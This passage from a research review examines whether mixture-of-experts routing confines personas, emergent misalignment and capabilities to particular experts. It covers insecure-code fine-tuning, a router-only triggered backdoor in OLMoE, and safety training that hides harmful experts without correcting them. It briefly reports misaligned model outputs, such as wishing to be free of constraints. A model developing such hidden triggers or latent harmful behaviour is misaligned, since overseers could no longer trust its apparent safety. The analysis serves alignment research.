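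A more basic problem with treating a mask as a persona's own machinery is that the mask can be enough to produce the persona without being exclusive to it. It has to keep the weights for grammar and common knowledge, which every persona needs, and many other masks might produce the same persona. As Lambert explains, the method may also work because it removes weights that push the model towards other personalities. In that case, the introvert would appear because the extravert's influence was gone, and it might have no weights of its own.

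The paper's causal test fits this explanation. The researchers applied the mask for one introverted type to Llama-3-8B and then restored the deleted weights one matrix at a time. In their examples, restoring an attention matrix in the first layer changed little. Restoring a feed-forward matrix in layer 3 moved the questionnaire score for perceiving against judging from 15–4 to 6–13, back towards the original model's type. This shows that the deleted weights had been suppressing the persona. To show that the remaining weights are specific to the persona, the researchers would have to delete them from the intact model and check that this impairs the introverted persona but not the extraverted one.

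### Users' preferences and the experts that handle them

In October 2026, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein linked traits to the experts of existing MoE models in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*. They trained OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8x7B to adapt to what a user wants. Each training example had a question, a system message describing the preferred kind of answer, and a matching answer written by GPT-4 Turbo. The preferences covered style, the reader's background knowledge, the amount of information and the avoidance of harm.

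The researchers trained the models in two stages. They first trained only the routers and counted which experts the new routers chose most often. They then froze the routers and trained only those experts. They measured progress with METEOR, which scores how closely an answer matches the wording of a reference answer, from 0 to 1. On the test most like the training data, Qwen3-30B-A3B's score rose from 0.31 to 0.35 after the first stage and to 0.37 after the second.

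About two-thirds of the improvement in Qwen3 therefore came from using existing experts differently. In Mixtral, training the experts contributed more. These results give some support to the idea that routing can affect a model's manner, but some of the gain may reflect a general shift towards GPT-4 Turbo's style rather than a better response to each user. An answer can also suit a user perfectly without matching the reference's wording.

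### How the preference features map to experts

To find out what the training had added, Islam and colleagues chose the middle layer where routing had changed most while remaining confident, which was layer 25 in Qwen3. There they trained a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes the hidden states of two models with one list of features. Each feature has one output vector for the tuned model and another for the original. The lengths of these vectors show which model the feature mainly describes:

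Δ = ½ · ((‖d_tuned‖ − ‖d_original‖) / (the longer of the two lengths) + 1)

A feature that describes both models equally has a Δ of 0.5. The researchers counted a feature as specific to the tuned model if its Δ was at least 0.9, meaning the original model's vector is at most a fifth as long as the tuned model's. In Qwen3, 157 of 65,536 features qualified, compared with 111 of 65,536 in OLMoE and 132 of 131,072 in Mixtral.

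The researchers then looked for an expert to match each feature. They took the examples in which the feature was most active, 400 of them for Qwen3, and searched within these for an expert that the router chose much more often on tokens where the feature was active than on other tokens. One Qwen3 feature, for instance, tracks how much the reader is supposed to know. It responds to words such as "audience", "background" and "advanced", and 52 per cent of the tokens on which it was active went to expert 101.

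Islam and colleagues summarise the mapping with two scores. Distinctiveness, which is one minus the average overlap between the experts of different features, was 0.94 for Qwen3. Stability, which measures how often the same expert ranks first when they resample the examples, was 0.81. They conclude that different preferences have distinct routing paths.

The distinctiveness score supports this less well than it seems to, because the features share experts more often than they would by chance. With one expert per feature and 128 to choose from, two features would have the same expert by chance once in 128 times, so random assignment would score about 0.99. The actual overlap of 0.06 is nearly eight times the chance level, and is what we would expect if the 157 features were spread evenly over only about 15 experts.

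Stability is the more informative score, because random assignment would almost never give the same expert twice. But a feature that responds to a few particular words would also have a stable expert if the router sends those words to the same expert. The researchers also chose the number of examples and experts by searching for settings that did well on these same two scores. They used each feature's strongest examples, which may not represent its weaker activity.

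Most of the features are also poorly suited to studying characters because they are mainly active on the system message (82 per cent in Qwen3 and 85 per cent in OLMoE). They respond to the request for a certain kind of answer, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found with Ling-mini that the routing of a request can be a poor guide to the routing of the reply. Mixtral is a partial exception, with 41 per cent of its features mainly active in the response.

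### Testing the preference experts

Islam and colleagues ran two experiments to check whether the features and experts affect the output. In the first, they ran the tuned model but replaced its hidden state at the chosen layer with the original model's, which disturbed its predictions. Adding the preference features back restored the predictions more fully than adding the same number of random features or features that both models share. The preference features therefore account for a good part of what the training changed, at least at that layer.

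In the second experiment, the researchers raised the original model's router scores for the experts linked to each kind of preference. This moved its predictions closer to the tuned model's than raising the scores of random experts did, which shows that the choice of expert matters. But the researchers had identified these experts from the tuned model's routing, so pushing the original model towards the same choices ought to make it more similar. They do not report whether raising the scores of the style experts leaves the model's handling of background knowledge unchanged, which would test whether the paths are separate.

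The paper's introduction calls the experts "necessary" for personalised behaviour, but the researchers only boosted experts and never switched them off. An expert can help when the router gives it more weight even if the behaviour doesn't depend on it.

The two-stage training limits how far the results apply to ordinary models. The researchers trained only the most popular experts in the second stage, which concentrated the changes in those experts. Fine-tuning that updates every expert might spread the changes out. A user's preference for a formal answer is also much narrower than a character with aims. The study makes it plausible that routing responds to how a model has to answer, but not that routing separates one speaker from another.

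### The same words from two characters

None of these studies compares routing between two characters who say the same words. The closest is still the comparison of 60 models solving the same mathematics problems, but each model generated its own wording.

Unless the wording is held fixed, the characters' vocabulary would affect the comparison, as the vocabulary of different domains does in OLMoE. Suppose one expert handles nautical words and routing depends only on the current word. If a pirate uses such words for 8 per cent of his tokens and the assistant for 0.5 per cent, the expert will run 16 times as often for the pirate. It would look like a pirate expert, although routing does not depend on who is speaking. Collecting more text would not help, because the characters would still use different words.

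A better experiment would give the model the same answer to process after two different system prompts, one for the assistant and one for the schemer. Researchers can supply the answer themselves, because the computation is the same whether or not the model wrote the preceding words. Since the words are identical, any difference in which experts process them must come from the context. A similar control showed that a text's subject affects which neurons matter even for the same tokens.

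The experiment would need further controls:

- Two prompts for the same character, in different words, would show how much routing changes just because the prompt does.
- The prompts should have the same length, so that each word of the answer is at the same position.
- In late layers, routing can depend on the word the model is about to produce. The schemer and the assistant may expect different next words even when the text so far is the same, so researchers should also look separately at the places where both expect the same word.

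The result is hard to predict. Wang and colleagues found that many of their persona-related features are active over long stretches of text, on words with no obvious connection to the character. Such features could influence routing even during a neutral sentence, if the router is sensitive to them.

If the two characters used different experts for the same words, researchers would still need an ablation to tell whether those experts affect the characters' abilities or only their tone.

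## 2025 and 2026: misaligned fine-tuning in mixture-of-experts models

Researchers who want to study a misaligned persona usually create one by fine-tuning a model on bad examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment this way in early 2025. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. About 20 per cent of its answers to the eight best-known test questions were misaligned. When other researchers gave similar training to some MoE models, the models showed almost no misalignment. One explanation is that routing confines the effects of the training to a few experts. If so, a misaligned persona could depend on experts that the assistant rarely uses.

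### The containment hypothesis

The hypothesis is based on the fact that, in an MoE model, a token's prediction loss changes an expert only if that expert runs on the token. If the router sends insecure code mostly to experts that handle code, training will mostly change those experts. When a user later asks for relationship advice, the router picks other experts, which have hardly changed. In a dense model, the same feed-forward networks process the code and the relationship advice, so a change made for one can easily affect the other.

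Any such containment can only be partial, because fine-tuning uses many tokens. Betley's training set had 6,000 examples. If each is 300 tokens long, Qwen3-30B-A3B makes 14.4 million expert selections per layer in one pass through the set, or about 112,500 per expert. An expert selected for code only a tenth as often as the average still learns from more than 11,000 tokens. Zhou and colleagues also found that even the experts most tied to a kind of text receive less than half of this model's selections on it. Training on code would therefore change many experts that also process conversation. Some containment might remain within those experts, since different kinds of text rely on different neurons.

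Attention is a bigger problem for the hypothesis, because every token goes through the same attention layers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares several misaligned fine-tunes and ranks their attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer, by how much they contribute to misaligned answers. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in every fine-tune. To the extent that misalignment depends on attention heads, routing cannot confine it to particular experts.

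The change that produces misalignment can also be very small. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it with a single adapter of rank one. Such an adapter replaces a matrix W with W + baᵀ, where a and b are vectors, so the output becomes

Wh + (a · h)b

For any input h, the adapter can only add a multiple of the vector b. This fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that a single toxic persona feature strongly controls misalignment in GPT-4o. If fine-tuning makes a change like this in attention, the change affects every token, whichever experts process it.

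Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose a mechanism that doesn't involve experts at all. A model represents more features than its hidden state has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. If training pushes the hidden state by an amount ε along the direction d of the feature it is meant to strengthen, another feature with direction u changes by

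ε(d · u)

when both directions have length 1. If the two have a cosine similarity of 0.3, the second feature gains 0.3 for every 1 that the first gains. A harmful feature that happens to lie close to the trained one grows with it, in a dense model or an MoE model.

### Sparser models and fewer misaligned answers

The first study of the question in MoE models was a 2025 workshop paper, *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models*. The researchers fine-tuned Mixtral 8x7B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B on insecure code and on unsafe medical advice. These models run 25, 12.5 and 6.25 per cent of their experts on each token, respectively. The sparser models, which run a smaller share of their experts, tended to show less emergent misalignment. The researchers suggest using sparsity to contain misalignment.

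Three models are very few for a correlation. If sparsity had no effect, they would still fall into the predicted order one time in six. They also come from different developers and differ in age, size and safety training. Mixtral's experts probably began as copies of one dense network, which could make them less separate regardless of how many of them run.

If sparsity does reduce misalignment, the reason may be reduced overlap between features rather than containment. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) found that features overlap less in models that run a smaller share of their experts. If the account by Minegishi and colleagues is right, less overlap would mean that fine-tuning accidentally strengthens harmful features less. Sparser models would then be less prone to emergent misalignment even if the same experts handled code and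 conversation.

The workshop team also fine-tuned specific experts on misaligned data, but the paper's abstract doesn't report the result. Fine-tuning specific experts tests containment better than comparing whole models does. If researchers trained only the experts used most for code, and the model then wrote bad code but gave normal advice, that would support the hypothesis. Bad advice as well would mean that those experts had not contained the effects of the training.

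In January 2026 a small team at a hackathon in London tried the original experiment on Nemotron-3-Nano, an NVIDIA model with about 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. It has 128 experts per layer, like Qwen3-30B-A3B, but it replaces much of the attention with Mamba layers, which compress earlier text into a running summary. The team trained it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, once with adapters and once by updating every parameter, and trained matching versions on secure code. They saved 34 fine-tuned versions during training and asked each one 24 questions, 50 times each.

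No version gave misaligned answers more than 0.6 per cent of the time. The worst version, from partway through the adapter training on insecure code, gave 7 out of 1,200, and the last version from that run gave one misaligned answer. The other run on insecure code, in which the team updated every parameter, had a faint effect. The model wished to be free from constraints in 9 of 10,800 answers, all of them to a question about its one wish. The team found no such answers from the original model or the versions trained on secure code.

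The result is weaker evidence for containment than the gap between 0.6 and 20 per cent suggests. The team ran each condition with only one random seed, so they could not measure how much the result varies between runs. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge nine of the versions and checked the other 26, including the original model, by searching for keywords and reading answers themselves. A keyword search can miss misconduct that nobody anticipated. They also had no dense version of Nemotron to compare with, and the Mamba layers could also have affected the result.

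The 20 per cent for GPT-4o is also a high estimate. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions after seeing which ones produced interesting answers. On Betley and colleagues' 48 preregistered questions, the rate was 6 per cent. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment, they counted 7.5 per cent of GPT-4o's answers as misaligned. Even these lower rates are at least ten times Nemotron's highest, so the difference still needs explaining.

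### Dense and MoE models in pairs

Comparing an MoE model with a dense model from the same family removes some of the differences between developers. Yan, Xu and He (2025) compared several such pairs in *Thinking Hard, Going Misaligned*, later retitled *When Thinking Backfires*. They studied a related effect, in which harmless training on mathematics makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests. To measure it, they gave each model 300 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning.

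The researchers fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. The share of requests that the models helped with changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Dense model | Change | MoE model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | +0.29 | OLMoE | −0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | +8.70 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.05 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +5.75 | Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | +11.28 | Mixtral 8x7B | +16.64 |

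Three of the four MoE models hardly changed, and Mixtral changed more than any dense model. This agrees with the workshop study, since Mixtral runs the largest share of its experts. But Mixtral also had the weakest safeguards of the MoE models before fine-tuning. In the first version of the paper, it helped with 35 per cent of the harmful requests at that stage, compared with 7 per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 10 per cent for Phi-3.5-MoE.

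Most of Mixtral's change had little to do with mathematics. As a control, Yan and colleagues rewrote the problems so that the model only had to copy a phrase from the text, such as the words for what Natalia sold to her friends. Fine-tuning on these versions raised Mixtral's rate by 13.31 points, so almost any fine-tuning seems to weaken its safeguards.

The advantage of MoE models over dense ones also depended on the training data. The later version of the paper includes training on solutions that a language model had edited to contain lazy reasoning, such as unchecked assumptions, while keeping the final answers correct. After this training, the MoE models were more harmful than the dense ones, and Mixtral was again the worst. A barrier between the mathematics and safety experts should have protected the MoE models here too, since the lazy solutions are also about mathematics.

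Yan and colleagues looked for such a barrier. They listed the 100 neurons that mathematics problems activated most consistently, and did the same for harmful requests. The two lists shared neurons in every layer of Qwen3-4B, but had none in common in 83 per cent of the layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. People now often use this result to argue for containment.

Much of this difference follows from the number of neurons. Each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 98,304 expert neurons. If the researchers had drawn 100 at random for each list, the two lists would share an average of 100 × 100 / 98,304, or about 0.1, neurons per layer. They would have none in common in about 90 per cent of layers, slightly more than the 83 per cent the researchers found. Qwen3-4B has about a tenth as many neurons per layer, so random lists would share about one neuron on average and have none in common in only about a third of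 layers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that training separated safety from mathematics in the MoE model.

The lists also show only which neurons were active, which doesn't establish that the model depended on them. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) found that none of the routing statistics they tested, such as how often an expert runs, predicted which experts OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite depend on. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to intervene on the neurons to confirm what the neurons do. Their analysis of how fine-tuning changes neurons covers only the dense models, so it can't show that any changes were confined to particular experts.

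### Large MoE models that became misaligned

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the most extensive test, with 12 open models from 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. They repeated this with a second random seed, though one model's second run is missing. They then gave the models 240 unfinished sentences to complete, including "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, and described a threat with a gun after training on insecure code.

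Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 for fully aligned. The effect of the insecure code is the difference between the two versions of the model:

Δ = (average score after secure code) − (average score after insecure code)

This comparison leaves out any harm that fine-tuning does whatever the data. Some of the results are below, with an asterisk where the insecure version was significantly worse:

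| Model | Design | Total parameters (billions) | Experts run per token | Δ, first seed | Δ, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | MoE | 671 | 8 of 256, plus 1 shared | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | MoE | 235 | 8 of 128 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| gpt-oss-120b | MoE | 120 | 4 of 128 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Dense | 70 | – | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | MoE | 30 | 8 of 128 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
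| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Dense | 8 | – | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Two of the seven MoE models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect with both seeds, while none of the five dense models did. Routing therefore does not prevent emergent misalignment. Low rates of misalignment are also common in dense models, so a low rate in an MoE model needs no special explanation.

The results also suggest that sparsity does not protect a model. Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B both run 8 of 128 experts, but only the larger one was consistently affected. DeepSeek-V3.1 runs an even smaller share of its experts and showed the largest effect, while gpt-oss-120b, which is as sparse as DeepSeek-V3.1, showed none.

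Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that size matters more than architecture. Across the 12 models and GPT-4o, total parameters correlated with Δ at r = 0.67. But total parameters may be the wrong measure of size. For any one token, DeepSeek-V3.1 uses about 37 billion parameters and Qwen3-235B about 22 billion, both fewer than the 70 billion of the dense Llama. If vulnerability depends on total size, a model becomes more vulnerable as it gains parameters that are idle most of the time. Under containment, it should become less vulnerable, because more idle experts should leave more of the model unchanged.

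But the study cannot separate the effect of size from that of architecture. It includes no dense model above 70 billion parameters, and the researchers had to use an outside estimate of 200 billion for GPT-4o. They warn that the two largest effects could account for the correlation. Turner and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in models with half a billion parameters, using different training data, so no minimum size holds for every dataset.

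All 12 models became significantly more misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice. This is partly because the subject is close to what the test measures, since many of the test's sentences are about harm and safety. Still, any barrier that stopped insecure code from affecting the rest of a model did not stop bad medical advice.

### Other reasons for a low rate

Two dense models can differ as much as a dense model and an MoE model. Betley and colleagues found a strong effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Chua and colleagues found no misalignment when they trained Qwen3-32B on insecure code. Both models are dense, have about 32 billion parameters and come from the same developer. Something other than MoE routing must protect Qwen3-32B from this data, and it could also protect Qwen3-30B-A3B.

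Training length can decide whether a study finds any effect. Schreiber and Goldstein trained for about 40 steps and tested the models along the way. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment at step 8, by which time it had learned at least 93 per cent of the coding task. In the one run where the base version of Qwen3-30B was affected, it was still safe at step 32, so a study that stopped there would have missed the effect. Short training is less likely to explain the lack of an effect in Nemotron, which the hackathon team tested up to step 749 of the adapter training.

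Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, put models through repeated cycles of misaligned and corrective training and found that the effects of both were very sensitive to superficial characteristics of the examples. Models seemed to recover quickly from misalignment, but most of that recovery disappeared once the researchers controlled for response length. Two studies could therefore disagree because their datasets differ slightly, even if their models have the same architecture.

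Part of the outcome may also be determined before fine-tuning starts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning and could predict from it how aligned the answers to each question would be afterwards. If models from different families represent the same questions differently, they could respond differently to the same training, whether or not they use mixture-of-experts layers.

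Which parameters the researchers train also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein put adapters on attention and on the feed-forward networks, so misalignment could have spread through attention even if the experts had contained their share of it. Common software for training MoE models often leaves the router fixed, as *Router Prior Bias* (2026) notes. Routing can still change, because training alters the hidden states that the router takes as input. Updating every parameter, training only adapters and freezing the router are different experiments, so a low rate of misalignment in one may not carry over to the others.

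GPT-4o is a poor example of a dense model because OpenAI has not published its architecture, and it may itself be an MoE model. If so, the best-known example of emergent misalignment would be another case in which MoE routing failed to contain the misalignment.

All these confounds arise from comparing different models, and researchers could avoid most of them by studying a single model. They could train Qwen3-235B on insecure code until it gives misaligned advice, then restore the original parameters of the experts that the router selects most often for code. If the advice stayed misaligned, the misalignment would have spread beyond those experts. If restoring the original attention matrices instead made the advice normal again, that would show that the misalignment had spread to those matrices.

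### A triggered behaviour that depends on one expert

An experiment on OLMoE comes closer to isolating the router's role. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes a model trained to behave normally unless its input contains a trigger. The researchers trained only the routers, which have about 2.1 million parameters in total, or 0.03 per cent of the model, and kept every expert frozen.

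After this training, the model showed the target behaviour on about 99.8% of inputs with the trigger, and its accuracy on normal inputs stayed the same. The researchers then identified the expert in each layer that the router favoured when the trigger was present. When they blocked these experts in all 16 layers, the rate fell to about 23% on average over eight random seeds. Blocking comparable experts had little effect, so the drop did not come simply from removing 16 of the model's 1,024 experts.

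Most of the effect came from the same expert in layer 2, whether the experiments blocked one layer at a time or altered the experts' outputs. This result is much more specific than any from the comparisons between models.

The researchers also checked a version of OLMoE that had not been trained on the bad data. Its router already sent inputs with the trigger to the same expert, but this had little influence on the output. Training the routers increased that influence. Comparing only expert selections could have missed this change, because the trigger reached the same expert before and after training.

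This resembles a schemer with its own path in some respects, since one kind of input changes the model's behaviour and the change depends on particular experts. But the trained behaviour is a narrow response to a trigger, while what a persona says is consistent across many topics. The remaining rate of 0.23 is also hard to interpret, because other experts may support part of the behaviour or the model may produce the target output that often anyway.

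Because the experts were frozen, the persona probably gained no new skill. Training changed when the routers use each expert and how heavily they weight it, but not what each expert computes from a given hidden state. Any knowledge the triggered behaviour requires was therefore already in the experts, the attention matrices or the vocabulary tables.

### Safety training that avoids experts without correcting them

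A small change in routing might hide bad behaviour as well as bring it out. In *RASA*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in models they had trained to refuse harmful requests. They suspected that ordinary safety training, which updates every parameter, works partly by routing requests away from the experts that help produce harmful answers. Those experts would keep their old parameters and could still contribute if the router chose them again.

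To test this, they recorded which experts the original OLMoE chose while it read a set of harmful requests that often got past its safeguards. They then made the safety-trained version use the same experts while reading the same requests. After that, it chose its own experts and wrote its answer normally. The share of harmless answers, in per cent, for three sets of requests was:

| Set of requests | Original model | After safety training | After safety training, with the original routing |
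|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | 99 | 61 |
| B | 10 | 100 | 54 |
| C | 24 | 100 | 55 |

Restoring the original routing removed only half to three-quarters of the improvement, so safety training had changed more than the routing. Liang and colleagues draw the same conclusion and describe the remaining improvement as a partial repair of the experts.

"Routing around" the experts somewhat overstates what happened. Liang and colleagues consider an expert critical if it ran more often when a request got past the safeguards than when the model refused it. The safety-trained model's use of these experts fell by only 15 to 18 per cent. Small shifts spread over many layers may have been enough to change the answer, or the important change may have been in other experts.

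Forcing an old routing pattern on a newly trained model may also weaken refusals by itself, because it makes the safety-trained experts work in combinations they were not trained for. This could happen even if safety training had corrected every expert. A useful control would impose an equally large routing change unrelated to the original model.

Liang and colleagues compare ordinary safety training with their own method, which corrects the critical experts while the router is frozen and then trains the router separately. Models trained with their method still gave 94 to 96 per cent harmless answers when the original routing was restored. But their routing was already five to nine times closer to the original than that of models given ordinary training, by a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Restoring the original routing therefore changed these models much less,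 and the method would have done better in this test even if its experts were no safer.

They also restored the original parameters of the corrected experts, which were 10 to 15 per cent of the experts in each layer. Harmless answers fell from 100 to 31 per cent, compared with 92 per cent when the same number of random experts were restored. This confirms that the correction is in the experts the researchers trained, which is unsurprising because most random experts would have had little or no correction to lose. A more informative test was copying the corrected experts into the original model without the retrained router. This raised the share of harmless answers from 10 to 74 per cent, so a minority of experts can change how the whole model responds.

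Between 86 and 96 per cent of the experts that Liang and colleagues' method selected were in the first four of OLMoE's 16 layers. The method picked early experts mainly because routing there varied more from one batch of requests to the next, although the average difference in expert use was about the same in every layer. The expert that controlled the triggered behaviour was also in an early layer. Early layers might be where the model recognises what kind of request it has received, much as the early Swahili experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B help it to read Swahili, but the high share of selected experts in those layers is weak evidence for this.

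Two other papers link refusal to limited parts of MoE models. *MESA* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) places it in a few experts, and *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) finds some of the relevant neurons in shared experts.

*RASA* shows that a model can stop showing a behaviour while keeping much of what produced it. After ordinary safety training, OLMoE answered almost every request harmlessly, but a different choice of experts brought many of the harmful answers back. This matters for personas because developers who train a schemer to behave like the assistant might likewise see its bad conduct disappear while the parameters behind it remain.

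The experiments on OLMoE locate a behaviour, which is easier than locating a capability. Blocking the expert in layer 2 mostly stopped the triggered response, but the researchers did not report whether the model became worse at mathematics or programming when the trigger was present. Liang and colleagues found that correcting the critical experts could change whether OLMoE refused a request, while scores on mathematics and exam questions stayed about the same or rose slightly.

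## 2021 to 2026: models trained so that capabilities sit in separable parts

Ordinary training puts little pressure on an MoE model to keep its abilities separate, and load balancing over small batches discourages separation. Some researchers have therefore made separation a goal of training. They decide in advance which parameters will learn from which text, then check whether removing those parameters also removes what the model learned from that text. Their results show what a model's architecture can be made to do, even if ordinary training never produces the same separation.

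### An expert for each source of text

Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMIX Layers*, replaced the learned router with a label. They collected text from eight sources, including US court opinions, medical papers, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews, and gave each source its own expert in every layer. If a document comes from source d, the weight of expert j for all of its tokens is

gⱼ = 1 if j = d, and 0 otherwise

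Every word of a court opinion goes through the legal experts in every layer, and no other experts are trained on it. But attention and the vocabulary table are trained on all eight sources.

A new document may have no label, so the researchers also let the model mix its experts. It weights them by how well each has predicted the text so far:

gⱼ ∝ p(text so far | source j) · p(source j)

For Reddit comments, mixing gave about 80 per cent of the weight to the Reddit experts, 11 per cent to those for general web text and 8 per cent to those for news. The largest version with mixing reached an average perplexity of 13.4, compared with 13.8 for a dense model. But a dense model that saw the name of the source at the start of each text also reached 13.4, so on familiar sources, separate experts predicted no better than a dense model given that label.

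Separation lets developers add and remove experts. To add research papers about COVID-19, the team copied the medical experts and trained only the copies, so the training could not erase anything the original model had learned. Adding experts for eight new sources lowered the largest model's perplexity on those sources from 17.0 to 12.5, while its perplexity on the old sources stayed at 13.4.

To test removal, they switched off one source's experts in the smallest version and compared the result with a model trained from scratch without that source. Some of the perplexities on text from the source in question:

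| Source | All experts | Its experts removed | Never trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Web text | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On average, removal had 83 per cent of the effect of never training on the source. Some of what the model learned from the source probably remains in attention and the vocabulary table, and Gururangan and colleagues warn that they cannot guarantee a removed source is fully forgotten. Perplexity also doesn't show what kind of ability the model lost. A model without its legal experts might know less law or only be worse at predicting how judges write.

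### Experts trained apart

In 2023 Gururangan and other colleagues published c-BTM, a method that needs no labels. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* describes it as sorting a corpus into clusters, training a whole language model on each, and running only a few of these models for any input. Each expert has its own attention, so the experts are more separate than in DEMix, but each also needs its own copy of grammar and common knowledge. A character trained this way would be a separate model.

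With FlexOlmo (2025), Weijia Shi and colleagues return to a single network. They divide the data into predefined domains, train experts on them separately and merge the experts into one MoE model. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) reports that subsets of these experts can run on their own, but that the fixed domains limit the model's overall performance. Domain labels can also be ambiguous, and a future task may not match any of them.

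### One pool of experts for each document

Wang, Bhagia and Min wanted groups of experts to form without anyone naming the domains. They relied on the fact that a document usually stays on one subject. Their model, EMO, chooses experts in two steps. The router first computes its usual probabilities p for every token, and averages them over the document's T tokens. The d experts with the highest averages become the document's pool:

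D = the d experts with the highest values of (1/T) Σₜ pₜ

Each token then goes to the highest-scoring experts within that pool. If d is 32, even a long document can use at most 32 of the layer's 127 routed experts, whereas in an ordinary model it could use nearly all of them.

When the researchers trained the model with a fixed pool of 32 experts, it did worse with subsets of other sizes. So they chose the pool size at random for each document, from 8 experts up to all of them.

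This design conflicts with load balancing over small batches. If one document uses 32 of the 128 experts evenly, the penalty for that document is 4, compared with 1 when all 128 are used evenly, and training became unstable. The team solved this by adding up expert use across all the processors before computing the penalty, as Qiu and colleagues had recommended, so that only the overall use has to be even.

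EMO has 14 billion parameters, of which about one billion are active for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, including one shared expert, and runs eight per token. The researchers trained EMO and an ordinary MoE model of the same design on a trillion tokens. With all experts available, EMO scored 42.8 per cent on MMLU, and the ordinary model scored 42.4. EMO was one or two points behind on the other four sets of tests.

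The models differed much more when the researchers kept only some of the experts. For each subject, such as physics, they ranked the experts by their average routing probability on sample questions, kept the highest-ranked ones and deleted the rest. They also tested a model with ordinary initial training that used the pool rule only in a final stage of 50 billion tokens. The MMLU scores, in per cent:

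| Experts kept in each layer | Pool rule throughout | Pool rule only in the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

The ordinary model lost about 10 points with 32 experts and about 15 points with 16 experts. On MMLU that would leave it at about 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The last column suggests that developers can give an ordinary model much of this structure late in its training.

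The researchers also grouped tokens by how the router treated them. In the ordinary model, the groups were prepositions, proper names and definite articles. In EMO, they were subjects and genres, such as health, US politics, news reporting, and reviews of films and books.

Each of EMO's subsets also includes the full attention layers and the shared expert, so the subsets are not self-contained physics or history models. They also did badly on MMLU's category of miscellaneous questions. In a smaller training run, subsets of 32 and 8 experts scored lower in this category than models of the same size trained from scratch.

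As with the personality masks, the test shows that the physics experts are sufficient for physics, but not that they are necessary. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest switching off experts for adult content or biomedical knowledge as a future use, but do not test it. EMO comes closer than an ordinary MoE model to separating capabilities, but the paper does not show that any capability is confined to one group of experts.

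### An explicit loss for routing by task

The training term that made routing follow tasks in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* takes the opposite approach and tells the router which expert to use:

L_router = −(average over tokens of log p(target expert))

A token adds 0.69 to this term if the router gives the right expert a probability of 0.5, but only 0.01 if the probability is 0.99.

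The paper also proves that a one-layer MoE model can keep its tasks fully separate. In the proof, a task consists of sentence patterns, such as "X is in Y", and a list of facts to fill them, such as Paris and France. One attention head extracts the pattern and another extracts the subject. The router reads only the pattern and sends the token to that task's expert, which looks up the fact. The expert needs at most

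L · (number of patterns) + N

neurons, where L is the length of the longest pattern and N is an upper limit on the number of facts. With five patterns of up to ten words and 200 facts, 250 neurons are enough, no matter how many other tasks the model has.

The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that training would produce it. It covers only the recall of facts. Because the router routes by sentence pattern, the construction works only if different tasks use different patterns, so it could not separate two characters who use the same sentences.

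The experiments that go with the proof are also small. They use a one-layer model and facts from an online database, with five sentence patterns and 200 pairs of names for each of 50 relations. The example of the separation has 20 tasks and seven experts, so the tasks still have to share experts.

### Controlling which parameters learn

DEMix and EMO control which experts run on a text. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, controls which parameters learn from it. Training adjusts each parameter according to the gradient, which gives the effect of small changes on the prediction loss. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the text. In its simplest form, the update is

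θ ← θ − η · m(z) · ∇L(z)

where θ stands for the parameters, η is the step size and ∇L(z) is the gradient for text z. The mask m(z) is 1 for parameters that may learn from the text and 0 for the others. The whole network still takes part in the prediction. Cloud and colleagues apply the mask to the signals that travel back through the layers rather than directly to the parameters, but the aim is the same.

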